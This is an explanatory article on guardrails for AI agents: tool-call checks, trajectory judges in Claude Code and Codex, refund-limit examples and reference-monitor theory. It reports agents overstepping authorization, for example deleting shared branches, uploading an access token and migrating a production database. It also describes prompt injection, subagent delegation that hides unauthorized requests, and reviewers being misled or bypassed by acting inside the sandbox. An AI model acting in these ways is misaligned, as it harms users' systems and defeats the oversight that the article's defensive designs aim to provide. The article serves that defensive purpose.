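# Guardrails for AI agents in production: tool checks, trajectory judges and test-first development

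## Agents, trajectories, guardrails and evals

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again, until the task is complete. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, search the web and update records. An agent that can delete files or pay out money can do so by mistake, so companies add guardrails, which are checks outside the model's reasoning that can allow, change, block or escalate what the agent reads, says or does. They also run evals, which are repeatable tests made up of tasks, a starting environment and a way of scoring what the agent did.

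People use the word "agent" more loosely than that. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found that customers applied it both to systems that work alone for long periods and to scripts with fixed steps. The company reserves the word for systems in which the model directs its own process and tool use, and calls a system a workflow if code fixes the path in advance. Researchers sometimes require less. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) counts as an agent any off-the-shelf model that can either reply in text or call one of a few tools, with no memory or planning. An error rate for one such decision does not apply to a run of fifty, so it helps to know which kind of agent a study tested.

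### The loop and its record

In an agent that handles refunds for a shop, for example, the model receives its instructions, the customer's message and a list of tools. It has no direct access to the payment system. To issue a refund, it produces a tool call, a structured request that names a function and its arguments, such as `process_refund` with a customer number, an order number and an amount. The harness, which is the software around the model, reads this request, applies the agent's permissions, runs the function and adds the result to the model's next input. The model may then call another tool or write to the customer. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists the usual ways this loop ends: a call to a tool that delivers the final output, a reply without a tool call, an error, or a cap on the number of turns.

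A trajectory is the ordered record of an agent's task, each action it took and what came back. Engineers also call it a transcript or a trace. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end of the run. An agent may end by saying "Your flight has been booked" when the airline's database holds no reservation. The article also points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together, so a score may change if either does.

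### From filters on text to checks on actions

Guardrails for language models began as filters on conversation. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) presented an open-source toolkit from Nvidia that acts as a proxy between the user and the model. Developers write dialogue rules in a small language called Colang. Separate "moderation rails" use a language model to check the user's message before it reaches the chatbot and the chatbot's answer before it reaches the user.

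Two months later Meta released a dedicated classifier. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) argued that older moderation services fell short because each enforced one fixed policy and none separated the risk in a user's request from the risk in a machine's answer. They fine-tuned a small Llama 2 model, using about 14,000 labelled examples for training and testing. The model reads a list of forbidden categories (such as "violence and hate" and "criminal planning"), an instruction to assess either the user or the chatbot, and the conversation. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe", with any violated categories. Researchers now call such a system a guard model, which *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) defines as an auxiliary model that assesses another model's inputs or outputs without modifying it.

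Checking the text covers most of what can go wrong with a chatbot that only writes, but an agent can also do harm through its tool calls. *Mind the GAP* (2026) observes that a person can filter or ignore a harmful paragraph, while a forbidden tool call may do irreversible damage as soon as it runs. In one case the paper describes, a frontier model replied that it had to follow data protection protocols, and a filter on the reply would have found nothing wrong, but in the same turn the model queried clinical data and exported a document with forbidden settings.

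Gupta and colleagues measured this gap. They wrote 2,304 prompts across finance, healthcare, education and law, posed each request both as plain chat and with tools available, and used 20 coded rules to flag unsafe tool calls. The five open models they tested refused between 44% and 76% of the harmful requests in chat. Of the requests that a model had refused, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe call once it had tools and ordinary prompting. Explicit safety reminders in the instructions lowered the rate from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3 14B. These are fairly small models, and the tool versions of the prompts named specific tools, so the wording changed along with the setting. I would not read the percentages as estimates for current commercial agents, but the experiment does establish that a refusal in text is poor evidence of what a model will do with tools.

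Another gap comes from how an agent connects to its tools. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a filter that checks each prompt and each response. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* explains that this filter does not check the arguments the model sends to a tool or the results the tool returns. Those results may contain a prompt injection, which is a set of instructions hidden in content the agent reads and intended to redirect it. AWS proposes checking at three points: before content reaches the model, before a tool runs, and after it returns. The checks around the tool make up tool validation, which covers a call's form, arguments and permission beforehand and its result afterwards.

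### Three refunds of $400

Suppose the shop lets its agent pay refunds of up to $500 without approval. Real products support almost exactly this rule. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* shows one that permits a refund only if the user is "John" and the amount is below 500. (The stated requirement is "$500 or less", so a refund of exactly $500 meets the requirement and fails the rule. Code enforces what someone wrote, which may differ slightly from what they meant.)

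A customer asks for a refund three times, and the agent pays $400 each time. The shop has paid out $1,200 without an employee reviewing any of it, although the refund limit was meant to make a person check large refunds.

A check on one message finds a polite request or a confirmation, with nothing violent or abusive in it. A check on one action correctly approves all three payments, because each uses a permitted tool, goes to a real customer and is under the limit. Only a check on the trajectory, which includes the earlier calls, can detect that the same customer has already received $400. It could stop the agent at the second payment, when the total reaches $800.

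Such a check doesn't need a model. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* describes rules that read the earlier calls in a session, including one that adds up transfers and forbids any that would make the total reach 3,000. With transfers of 1,000 each, the first two go through and the third does not. The sum covers only one session, so it would not combine refunds from three separate conversations. A running total also cannot distinguish a customer who returned three chairs from one who claimed three times for the same chair.

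Drawing that distinction requires reading the order numbers and the reasons given, and developers usually give this work to a second model. A runtime judge is a model that rules on another model's proposed action before the action runs. Anthropic and OpenAI both attach one to their coding agents. A judge whose input includes earlier steps of the run is a trajectory judge. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) formally defines such a judge as a function that takes the history and a proposed action and returns a verdict (allow, warn, block or review), a risk level, a confidence and an explanation. A per-action rule is the special case that ignores the history.

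*StepGuard* (2026) accordingly gives its judge different prompts for single steps and whole trajectories. For a step, the judge must decide whether the action follows injected instructions, relies on untrusted information, exceeds the authorized scope or advances a harmful workflow. For a trajectory, it must weigh evidence, intent and consequences across the run and name the first or main unsafe step. In the refund example, that step is not obvious. The second payment took the total past the limit, but a reasonable shop might object only to the third.

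These checks do not help with actions that bypass them. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) starts from the premise that a control can evaluate only the actions that pass through it. The share of actions that do so is the control's coverage. Placement can limit coverage even within one product. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, input guardrails in its toolkit run only for the first agent in a chain, and tool guardrails run only on the tools to which the developer attached them. A $500 limit on `process_refund` would therefore not apply to a second tool that issues store credit.

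### Graders and evals

A grader, which may be code, a person or a model, scores a run after it has ended. The score comes too late to block an action such as a payment, but testers can use it to keep a bad version of the agent from reaching customers. In Anthropic's terms, an eval consists of tasks with defined success criteria, and each attempt at a task is a trial. Testers run several trials per task because a model may act differently on the same input.

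Anthropic sketches an eval for a refund agent that combines several graders. Code checks that the database shows a resolved ticket and a processed refund. It also checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the refund to $100 or less and sent a confirmation, and that the conversation took no more than ten turns. A model scores the agent's empathy and the clarity of its explanation. Code graders are cheap and repeatable but may reject a valid solution that the developer did not foresee. Model graders can handle open-ended answers but need calibration against human graders, who set the standard but are slow and expensive.

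An agent with the $400 flaw could pass this kind of eval every time, since each task contains only one refund. To catch the flaw, someone has to anticipate a customer coming back for another refund, write that task, and have a grader add up the payments. Some teams write such tasks before or alongside the agent and use the results to decide which changes to ship, which is called eval-driven development.

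### Error rates when danger is rare

A guardrail's false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks. Its false-negative rate, or miss rate, is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through. Recall is one minus the miss rate. Precision is the share of blocked actions that were dangerous.

All of these figures depend on what counts as one case. The per-action rule makes no errors if testers label each of the three $400 refunds separately, since each is harmless on its own, but it misses a dangerous run if they label the run as a whole.

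Precision also depends on how common dangerous actions are. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, 100 of them dangerous, and its guardrail has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The guardrail catches 90 dangerous actions, misses 10 and raises 999 false alarms. Its precision is 90 divided by 1,089, or about 8%, so an employee would review about twelve alarms for each real danger. For half the alarms to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. Overall accuracy is misleading here because this guardrail gives the right verdict on 99.0% of actions, while one that allowed everything would be right on 99.9%.

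Rebedea and colleagues tested their moderation rails, an early chatbot filter, on equal numbers of harmful and helpful prompts. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the system blocked close to 99% of the harmful prompts (the model alone blocked 93%) and 2% of the helpful ones, so about 98% of the prompts it blocked in this test were harmful. If only one prompt in a thousand were harmful, the system would, at the same rates, block 99 harmful prompts and 1,998 helpful ones per 100,000, a precision below 5%.

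Longer runs are more likely to be interrupted by a false alarm. At a 1% false-positive rate, a run of 50 harmless actions has about a 40% chance of at least one, if the errors are independent. The delay depends on how the guardrail responds. A block that the agent can work around takes a few seconds, while a pause for human approval may leave a customer waiting until morning.

### Kinds of evidence

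Claims about guardrails rest on very different sorts of work, and each sort suits a different question.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Published designs | Which checks does a company describe, and where do they sit? |
| Formal analysis | Under stated assumptions, what can a rule never let through? |
| Benchmark experiments | How do different judges compare on the same labelled cases? |
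| Measurement studies | Which of an agent's actions does a check actually see? |
| Development practice | How do teams decide whether a change ships? |
| Company figures | What error rates does a company find in its own product, by its own labels? |
| Outside tests | Does the guardrail hold when independent testers try to defeat it? |
| Surveys and field reports | Which protections do working teams report using, and where do they struggle? |

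A benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases can measure a guardrail's recall and false-positive rate, but not the precision a company will see in use, because the benchmark's designers chose the share of harmful cases. Live traffic has the true share, but recall is harder to measure there. In the example, reviewers can count false alarms by checking the 1,089 actions the guardrail blocked, but to count misses they would have to search the 98,911 it allowed for the 10 it should have stopped.

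## Published designs: what deployed agents share

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents that edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. Both used to ask the user before most risky steps, but the companies found that users tired of answering. Some users approved commands without understanding them, and others switched the prompts off. Each company then built a runtime judge to approve or block actions in the user's place. Anthropic calls its system auto mode, and OpenAI calls its system Auto-review. Both companies have published enough detail for an outsider to follow a command from start to finish.

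### One command in Claude Code

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's log of internal incidents, in which a developer asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches". The agent lists the branches on the team's shared server, selects some by a pattern in their names and issues a command to delete them. In other incidents the agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and tried to run migrations on a production database. Anthropic calls such actions overeager because they were meant to help the user but went beyond what the user had authorized. An agent may also do damage through an honest mistake, a prompt injection or a goal of its own. Anthropic tuned its judge to catch overeager actions and honest mistakes because it had examples of those from internal testing.

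Auto mode checks each action in a fixed order, and the first step that matches decides the outcome. *Permission modes*, Anthropic's documentation for the current product, puts permission rules first. The user or the user's organization writes these rules in advance to allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt, and no model is involved in applying them. Next, with a few exceptions, the harness allows any action that only reads and any edit to a file inside the project folder. Developers can review those edits later through version control, which records each change to the code. Everything else goes to the judge. The deletion command is neither a read nor a file edit, so it goes to the judge unless a rule already covers it.

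Allow rules could have let many commands bypass the judge. Many users had already set Claude Code to allow any command that starts with `python`, and a Python command can do almost anything. Auto mode therefore suspends these broad rules while it is on and keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run the project's tests. Even a narrow rule may let a destructive argument through without the judge checking it. Anthropic offers a setting that suspends every allow rule for shell commands, but nearly every shell command then requires a judge call and a short wait.

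The judge works in two stages. It first outputs a single token (the smallest unit of text a model produces) meaning block or allow, and it is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it allows the deletion, the command runs. If it flags the deletion, it reads the same input again with a different final instruction and reasons in writing before giving a verdict. Almost all of the prompt is unchanged, so the system can reuse most of the computation from the first stage. The second stage clears most of the first stage's many false alarms, but it also lets through a few dangerous actions that the first stage had flagged. It doesn't review commands that the first stage allowed, so it can't catch any dangerous ones among them.

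Anthropic's judge blocks the branch deletion because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. The judge follows a fixed template with slots for the customer's own policy. Its instructions are to assess what an action would do, whatever the command looks like. A chain of commands counts as one action, and if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the judge assesses the script's contents. In the slots, the customer specifies which repositories, storage and internet domains to trust, what to block and which exceptions to make. By default the judge trusts only the project folder and the servers that the repository already used when the session began.

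The blocking rules come in tiers. Hard denies apply whatever the user says, and the built-in one covers sending data outside the trusted environment. Soft denies cover actions such as a force push, which overwrites a project's shared history. A listed exception can lift a soft deny, and so can the user, by describing the exact action. For a force push, the user has to name the branch, so "You can force-push" is too general. One approval normally covers one action. The first design had no hard denies, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) lists them among recent additions.

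Users can also forbid actions in conversation. If a developer writes "don't push", the judge blocks pushes until the developer lifts the restriction, even if the agent concludes that a condition attached to it has been met. The judge finds the restriction by rereading the conversation at each check. In long sessions, the software condenses older messages to save space, which can remove the restriction. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which doesn't depend on the conversation.

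The run continues after a denial. The harness returns the denial to the agent as the result of the tool call, with a reason and an instruction to look for a safer route without working around the block. In the branch example, the agent could ask which branches the user meant. Continuing the run also limits the damage from false alarms, since most of them require only one retry. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to answer prompts again.

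Unattended runs have nobody to answer a permission request. Anthropic originally ended the process when such a run reached either limit on denials, and described the limits as a backstop against an agent that keeps pushing towards something the user wouldn't want. In the current version, if the developer hasn't set up another way to ask for permission, the harness refuses the action and the agent carries on. The judge still checks each later action before it runs, but repeated denials no longer end the run.

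### Tool results and subagents

The judge checks the agent's actions, while a separate probe scans web pages, files and command output for signs of an attempt to redirect the agent before the agent reads them. If the probe finds any, it leaves the content in place and adds a warning to treat it as suspect and return to the user's request. To succeed, a prompt injection must therefore influence the agent despite any warning, then lead it to issue a tool call that the judge accepts. The judge never reads the injection's text. Anthropic argues that this makes the two layers much harder to defeat together than either is alone. The argument is reasonable, but only tests can measure how much harder.

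On long tasks, an agent may delegate part of its work to a second agent, called a subagent. The subagent receives the main agent's instruction in the place where a user's message would normally appear. If the main agent decides by itself to delete the branches and delegates that job, the request therefore looks authorized within the subagent. To catch this, Claude Code has the judge assess the task before the subagent starts, while the record still shows that the user never asked for the deletion.

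The judge then checks the subagent's actions as they come, under the same rules as the main agent's. When the subagent finishes, the judge reviews its work again, in case something the subagent read redirected it. If the judge finds a problem in this review, the main agent still receives the subagent's report, but with a warning at the top. Current versions also review the messages that agents send one another.

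### The same command in Codex

Codex instead runs its agent inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and systems the agent can reach. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the default on a developer's machine is that the operating system enforces the sandbox, the agent can typically touch only the current workspace, and network access is off. Auto-review does not check actions that stay inside the sandbox.

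Deleting branches on a shared server requires network access, so under these defaults the agent has to ask permission to leave the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the requests that go to a reviewer instead of a person. They include commands that need wider permissions, blocked network connections, edits outside the permitted folders and some calls to outside tools. The reviewer is also a Codex agent, but its only job is to approve or deny each request and give its reasons. Turning on auto-review changes who answers these requests but doesn't give the main agent any new permissions.

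OpenAI uses a separate model to review agent actions partly because of how the main agent is trained. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, point out that OpenAI optimizes the main agent to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat a permission boundary as one more obstacle. A reviewer in its own model call doesn't have that task to finish, and OpenAI can test and improve the reviewer's policy separately. At launch in April 2026, the reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting.

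In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and only 720 went to the reviewer. If the sandbox permits writing in the workspace, the agent can delete files there without review, even ones that version control doesn't yet track. Claude Code would send a command to delete such a file to its judge, whose default rules cover the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. OpenAI's design allows some damage inside the workspace in exchange for a boundary that doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

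After a denial, Codex gives the agent the reviewer's reasons and tells it to take a materially safer path or stop and ask the user. The user can approve one retry of the exact action, but the reviewer checks the retry too and may still refuse it if the policy does not let users override that kind of denial.

Codex stops the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews in that turn. Anthropic also sets a limit of three in a row, but its second limit counts total denials over the session, while OpenAI's in effect measures a rate. If a judge denied every sixth request it reviewed, Claude Code would pause after 120 reviews, but Codex would never reach ten denials in 50, so the agent could continue indefinitely. For the same reason, occasional false alarms eventually interrupt a long Claude Code session but don't stop a Codex turn.

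OpenAI's own staff work under further restrictions. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a network policy that allows expected internet domains, blocks some by name and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Fixed rules let the agent run common harmless commands, such as viewing proposed code changes, outside the sandbox. Administrators set requirements that employees can't override. Codex also exports a log of prompts, approval decisions and tool results. When security software raises an alert, another AI agent reads these logs to judge whether the event was expected behavior, an innocent mistake or something serious, and passes its analysis to the security team. That agent works after the event, so it can't block the action, but it can examine actions inside the sandbox that Auto-review never receives.

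The details above describe Auto-review as OpenAI documented it in spring 2026. A footnote in Anthropic's announcement of August 7, 2026 mentions a new version from the week before.

### What each judge reads

Both are trajectory judges, but they receive different parts of the trajectory.

| Material | Claude Code's judge | Codex's reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's visible messages | No | Yes |
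| Agent's hidden reasoning | No | No |
| Tool calls | Yes, except read-only lookups | Relevant ones |
| Tool outputs | No | Relevant ones |
| Fresh information | The harness reports unsaved work before some destructive commands | The reviewer can run read-only checks, but rarely does |

Anthropic removes the agent's messages from the judge's input because they could lead to a bad decision. For example, an agent might write that a target is "definitely agent-owned", and the judge might accept this as true. The company also removes tool outputs because hostile instructions usually arrive there. The judge can often work without them. If a file contains instructions to send the project's passwords to an outside address and the agent tries to follow them, the judge can block the transfer without seeing the file, because the user never requested the transfer.

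Anthropic also compared several versions of the judge. The judge did worse on the company's test set of overeager actions when it also received the agent's messages and the tool outputs. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent less room to present its own account of events. With tool calls alone, the judge missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things the user had plainly requested. Anthropic compromised by giving the judge both user messages and tool calls. This evidence is useful but thin, because Anthropic gives the direction of each difference without the figures, and the set of real overeager actions it describes in the same article contains 52 cases.

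Leaving outputs out of the judge's input causes problems in ordinary work. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job `abc123`, the judge can't determine whether the agent found that ID in a query or made it up. If the agent runs a command to check whether a repository is public, the judge receives the command but not the result, so it can't confirm that the repository is public. A command to delete the folder a variable points to poses the same problem if nothing in the judge's input shows the variable's value. The default rules block such a command until the user names the folder or the agent writes out the full path.

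Anthropic has filled some of these gaps by adding selected facts to what the judge sees. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the harness checks the state of the repository and gives the judge a description of what could be lost. The judge now reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent. Developers can also attach notes for the judge to a tool's result. These additions apply when Claude Code itself sends requests to the judge. Newer versions can instead have Anthropic's server review actions as part of the main session.

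OpenAI's reviewer has access to the raw outputs, or at least the relevant ones, so it could trace the job number to the query that returned it. But hostile text in an output may also reach the reviewer. A change to Codex's open-source code, titled *Add guardian follow-up reminder* in a copy on a third-party site, includes a prompt that tells the reviewer to treat the transcript, tool results and proposed action as untrusted evidence rather than as instructions. Asking a model to resist influence is a weaker protection than deleting the text. Trębacz and colleagues don't report how well the reviewer would perform without the outputs.

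Anthropic's comparison doesn't show which choice is better for Codex, because it used a different judge on a different mix of actions. OpenAI's reviewer handles only requests to leave a sandbox, where knowing what a network address returned earlier may matter more. Finding out which is better would require running both inputs through the same judge on the same cases.

Neither company presents its judge as a defense against a model that is hiding a goal. Anthropic regards its judge as complementing the monitoring of the agent's written reasoning, because the judge could stop a harmful action even when the stated reasons look innocent, and the monitoring could catch a harmful intention behind an innocent-looking action. Trębacz and colleagues add that a model could act only inside the sandbox, where its actions are not visible to Auto-review.

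### Agents outside the code editor

The designs for other kinds of agents are less alike. Before a tool runs, AWS's sample code for tool validation sends each piece of text in the call to a filter separately. If the filter flags any piece, the code cancels the call. If it flags a tool's result, the code replaces the result with a notice, whereas Anthropic's probe leaves the result in place and adds a warning. AWS suggests stricter settings for a tool that searches the web than for one that reads internal records, and recommends adding fixed format checks, which take little compute.

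The filter looks for things such as personal data, forbidden topics and harmful content. It doesn't receive the history of the run, and the sample doesn't check whether the user authorized the action. For the shop that paid three $400 refunds, the sample wouldn't pass the amount to the filter if the tool takes it as a number, because the code checks only text. A developer would have to add AWS's running-total rules separately.

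A guide from Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, gives models a smaller role. It recommends using them to screen incoming content and having ordinary code decide what the agent can do. In its example of a refund agent, the software denies a refund if the requester isn't an administrator, pays it automatically if it is $100 or less, and otherwise waits for a person to approve it. A digital signature ties each approval to the exact tool and arguments, so someone can't forge one by editing the conversation their browser sends back. The agent also has to stop after ten steps.

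Under Vercel's rule, a person would review all three $400 refunds, but three $90 refunds would go through without review, so the original problem remains for smaller refunds. The guide favors fixed rules because a rephrased attack can get past a screening model but can't call a tool that the developer never connected. It also warns that a privileged process outside the sandbox is open to persuasion if it decides on each command individually. The warning is about designs in which a person or a program makes those decisions, and the judges in Claude Code and Codex have a similar role.

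OpenAI recommends a different design for business assistants. Its *Building Governed AI Agents* (2026) builds an assistant for a private equity firm, in which one agent routes questions to specialists. Guardrails check the system's inputs and outputs, a shared software package applies the company's policy in each application, and tracing records what the agents did. Developers measure the guardrails' precision and recall and send adversarial requests through the same pipeline as ordinary ones. The design relies more on central policy and testing than on a judge that approves each action. The differences between Codex and this assistant suggest that guardrails depend at least as much on the type of agent as on the company that builds it.

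### Which parts recur

The table below compares the two coding agents with the AWS sample and the Vercel guide. If a part is missing from a design, the company may still sell it elsewhere.

| Part | Claude Code | Codex | AWS sample | Vercel guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Optional sandbox for shell commands | Sandbox, with network off by default | Not in the sample | Sandbox with a list of permitted domains |
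| Fixed rules | Allow, ask and deny rules before the judge | Rules for commands and domains | Optional format checks and lists of permitted values | Typed arguments, amount thresholds, step limits |
| Tool validation | Judge before the call, probe on the result | Reviewer before calls that need approval | Filter on text arguments and results | Argument checks before the call, screening of results |
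| Model judge | Reads user messages and earlier calls | Reads a compact transcript | Content filter without history | Content screening only |
| Human escalation | Chosen actions, and after repeated denials | When the agent finds no safer path | Not in the sample | Chosen tools and amounts |
| Logging | Record of denied actions | Prompts, decisions and results | Not in the sample | Every model request |
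| Evals | Real and synthetic actions | Internal traffic and synthetic cases | One trial prompt | Recommends regression tests |

All four designs check at least some tool calls before they run, and all four allow for fixed rules. Three include some form of isolation, and three involve a person. The claim of convergence holds to that extent. These companies agree that filtering conversation isn't enough and that some limits should not rely on the main model to follow them.

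Only the two coding agents have a trajectory judge, a model that reads earlier steps and checks whether the user authorized the next one. AWS and Vercel also use models, but to classify content, so their designs can't use the history of the run to recognize an unauthorized action.

The two coding agents also use their judges at different points. Anthropic's judge reviews most commands that could have effects beyond ordinary file edits, with or without a sandbox. The judge in OpenAI's Codex reviews only actions that the sandbox would otherwise block. If the user hasn't turned on Anthropic's sandbox, the judge may be the last check before a command affects the user's files. In Codex, a sandbox that is too permissive can let harmful actions run without review.

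Coding agents may also be an unusual case. They can run almost any command, so a developer can't list every safe action in advance, and a model that interprets commands is worth using. A refund agent may have only five tools, so a few rules about amounts and accounts could catch most problems, and a judge would add delay and its own errors. Four companies are too few to establish that pattern. Microsoft and Google also have agent platforms, and companies that specialize in customer service may have settled on a different design.

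### Shared problems and borrowed answers

Published designs resemble each other partly because an agent's loop has only a few places for a check: when content comes in, before a tool runs, after it returns and before an answer goes out. Two teams working independently would probably both put a check before the tool call, because that is the last chance to prevent the action.

The companies also saw the same behavior among users. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff had rules allowing every command beginning with `python`, and Anthropic found similar rules in its customers' settings. Each company could see from its own data that approval prompts were driving users to remove protection, which is a good reason to build an automatic approver whether or not a competitor has one.

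Vercel's borrowing is the easiest to document because its guide cites its sources. The guide quotes Anthropic on keeping credentials out of the sandbox and cites Claude Code's sandbox as a way to reduce needless prompts, so Vercel's agreement with Anthropic on these points is not independent support for them. Several of the guide's risk categories come from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes lists of common security weaknesses. The guide also reflects commercial interest, since each of its five layers corresponds to something in Vercel's product range.

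The evidence is mixed on whether Anthropic and OpenAI learned from each other's designs. Both systems set a limit of three denials in a row, and both return a reason for each denial with a warning against workarounds. OpenAI's code is public, and Anthropic commissioned tests of OpenAI's product, so each company could have learned from the other. But three is an obvious number to choose, and the judges differ in how they handle tool outputs and which actions they review. Shared problems are enough to explain why both companies built a judge, but published documents can't establish where each detail came from.

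If four teams had arrived at the same design separately, each after its own failures, their agreement would be some evidence for the design. The evidence would be weaker if two of them had read the other two teams' work, because there would be fewer than four independent opinions. Even independent teams can share a mistaken assumption.

### From a document to a running system

A design document describes what the software should do under certain settings, and customers change those settings. Claude Code, for example, lets an organization write its own list of soft denies. According to Anthropic, this list replaces every built-in soft rule, including those against force pushes and production deployments, unless it contains a marker that means "include the defaults". Two companies can therefore both use auto mode while their judges block quite different things. Deployments of AWS's sample may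 differ even more, because an agent has none of these checks until a developer attaches them.

Published descriptions can also become outdated as products change. Anthropic originally described unattended runs as ending after three denials in a row, but the current version doesn't do this by default.

A system can also work exactly as designed and still fail. Vercel recounts a case from Anthropic in which the sandbox enforced every limit correctly but data still left the system, because the agent followed instructions in content it had permission to read. Trębacz and colleagues report that people and automated tools misled Auto-review into approving commands that the user had not approved. Measuring how often such failures happen requires tests with a known number of attacks, or a careful search through real use, because a diagram of the system doesn't show it.

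The published documents reveal little about how many people rely on these protections. OpenAI said in April 2026 that Auto-review accounted for most of the text its employees processed in the Codex desktop app. Anthropic names Adobe, Nuro, Gusto and Garner Health as companies that run auto mode by default. These are real deployments, but OpenAI was describing its own staff, and Anthropic chose which companies to name. Anthropic has also made auto mode the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code, a code editor. This probably raises use a good deal, though users can leave auto mode by pressing two keys.

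## Checks on tool calls: what they guarantee and what they miss

All four designs compared above allow some checks to be written in ordinary code, which returns the same result for the same input. A developer can therefore state exactly which calls such a check will block, which nobody can do for a model judge. The guarantee covers only calls that reach the check, and only faults that someone has written as a rule.

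### From the form of a call to its result

When the shop's agent calls `process_refund`, the harness first checks the form of the call: whether the tool exists, whether the call includes the customer number, order number and amount, and whether the amount is a number. Developers often write these requirements in JSON Schema, a standard format for describing structured data. A failed check is easy to recover from, because the harness can return the error and let the model correct the call. The check rejects an amount of "four hundred" but accepts 40000 from a model that has mistakenly given the amount in cents.

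Limits on values come next, since code can compare an amount with a limit only if the amount is a number. Here is the shop's limit in the rule language that Shi, He and colleagues introduced in *Progent* (2025):

```
forbid process_refund when { not (amount <= 500) },
    fallback request user inspection
allow process_refund when { 0 < amount }
```

Progent applies "forbid" rules first, so a refund above $500 goes to a person. The second rule allows any other refund with a positive amount. Progent blocks any call that matches no rule, including a refund of minus $50.

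A permission check then determines whether this user may refund this order. The harness should take the user's identity from the login session, because the model fills in the arguments and may enter someone else's customer number. Policy languages from cloud computing suit this step. Cedar, the AWS language that can express the shop's refund limit, allows or denies each request based on the user, action, resource and context. Rego, the language of the open-source Open Policy Agent, applies similar rules to any structured data. Shi and colleagues consider existing policy languages unsuited to agents because agents' needs change during a task, but this matters less for a shop whose refund rules stay the same all day.

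Each of the three $400 refunds passes all of these checks. To stop the second one, the harness has to keep a running total of the refunds it has allowed for each customer. If a new request would bring the total to $500 or less, the harness allows the call and updates the total. Otherwise it asks a person.

The language that Wang, Poskitt and Sun presented in *AgentSpec* (2025) can express this rule:

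```
rule @refund_total
trigger process_refund
check refund_total_exceeds(500)
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is the event that activates the rule, the check is a condition, and the last part is the action to take if the condition holds. A developer has to write `refund_total_exceeds` as an ordinary function, which can read the user's request and the trajectory so far. Progent's conditions cover only the arguments of the current call, so its rules can't add up earlier refunds.

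The total works only if the harness gets a few routine programming details right. If the harness adds the amount only after the payment system replies, it may check two simultaneous calls against a total of zero and allow both payments. It therefore has to reserve the amount before paying and release it if the payment fails. The total also has to persist between conversations and include payments made through other tools, such as store credit.

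The last check comes after the call returns. The harness can compare the payment system's receipt with the requested order and amount, and it can screen any text in the result for prompt injections. After a timeout, it's unclear whether the customer received the money, and an agent that tries again may pay twice. Payment systems commonly accept a unique key with each request, so that repeating the request with the same key has no further effect. A result check can't reverse a refund, but it can keep the agent from acting as if a failed payment had gone through.

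### The reference monitor

In a 1972 computer security study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described when a check like this amounts to a guarantee. His model was a reference monitor, a component that allows or denies a program's attempts to use protected resources. He required that every attempt pass through it, that the program be unable to alter it, and that it be small enough for people to test and analyze completely.

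The first requirement depends on how many ways an agent can affect the world. Shi and colleagues check tool calls because "all external effects of an agent occur through them". If that is true of an agent, checking every tool call covers everything it does, but the coverage is only partial if the agent can also start programs that open their own network connections.

The second requirement covers the check's code and everything the check relies on. An agent that can edit its own rule file, or the record of the running total, can change its own limits. Yang's AgentTrust, a tool-call checker, runs in the same process as the agent's software and assumes that this software is trustworthy. That assumption is reasonable for catching an agent's mistakes, but the checker gives no protection if someone has taken over the software, because the software could then stop calling it.

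Progent's core check easily meets the third requirement because it is only eight lines of pseudocode. A model judge can't meet it, because nobody can check every input that might change its verdict. But even a perfect reference monitor may enforce a badly written rule, such as a refund limit with an extra zero.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider asked which policies a monitor can enforce if it observes only the run so far and can only halt it. He treated a run as a sequence of steps that may continue forever. In the simplest case, a policy divides all possible runs into acceptable and unacceptable ones.

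At each step the monitor knows what has happened and nothing about what will follow. It has grounds to halt the run only if the next action would make the run unacceptable whatever came afterwards. If the monitor is to catch every unacceptable run, each of them must therefore contain a point beyond which nothing can repair it. Let P be the set of acceptable runs, σ a run and σ[1..i] its first i actions. The condition is

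$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\forall \tau:\; \sigma[1..i]\,\tau \notin P$$

where τ stands for any continuation, including none. Policies that meet this condition are safety properties, and they have the form "X never happens". The refund total is one. Once the agent has paid a customer more than $500 without approval, no later action changes that fact, so the monitor can halt the run just before the payment.

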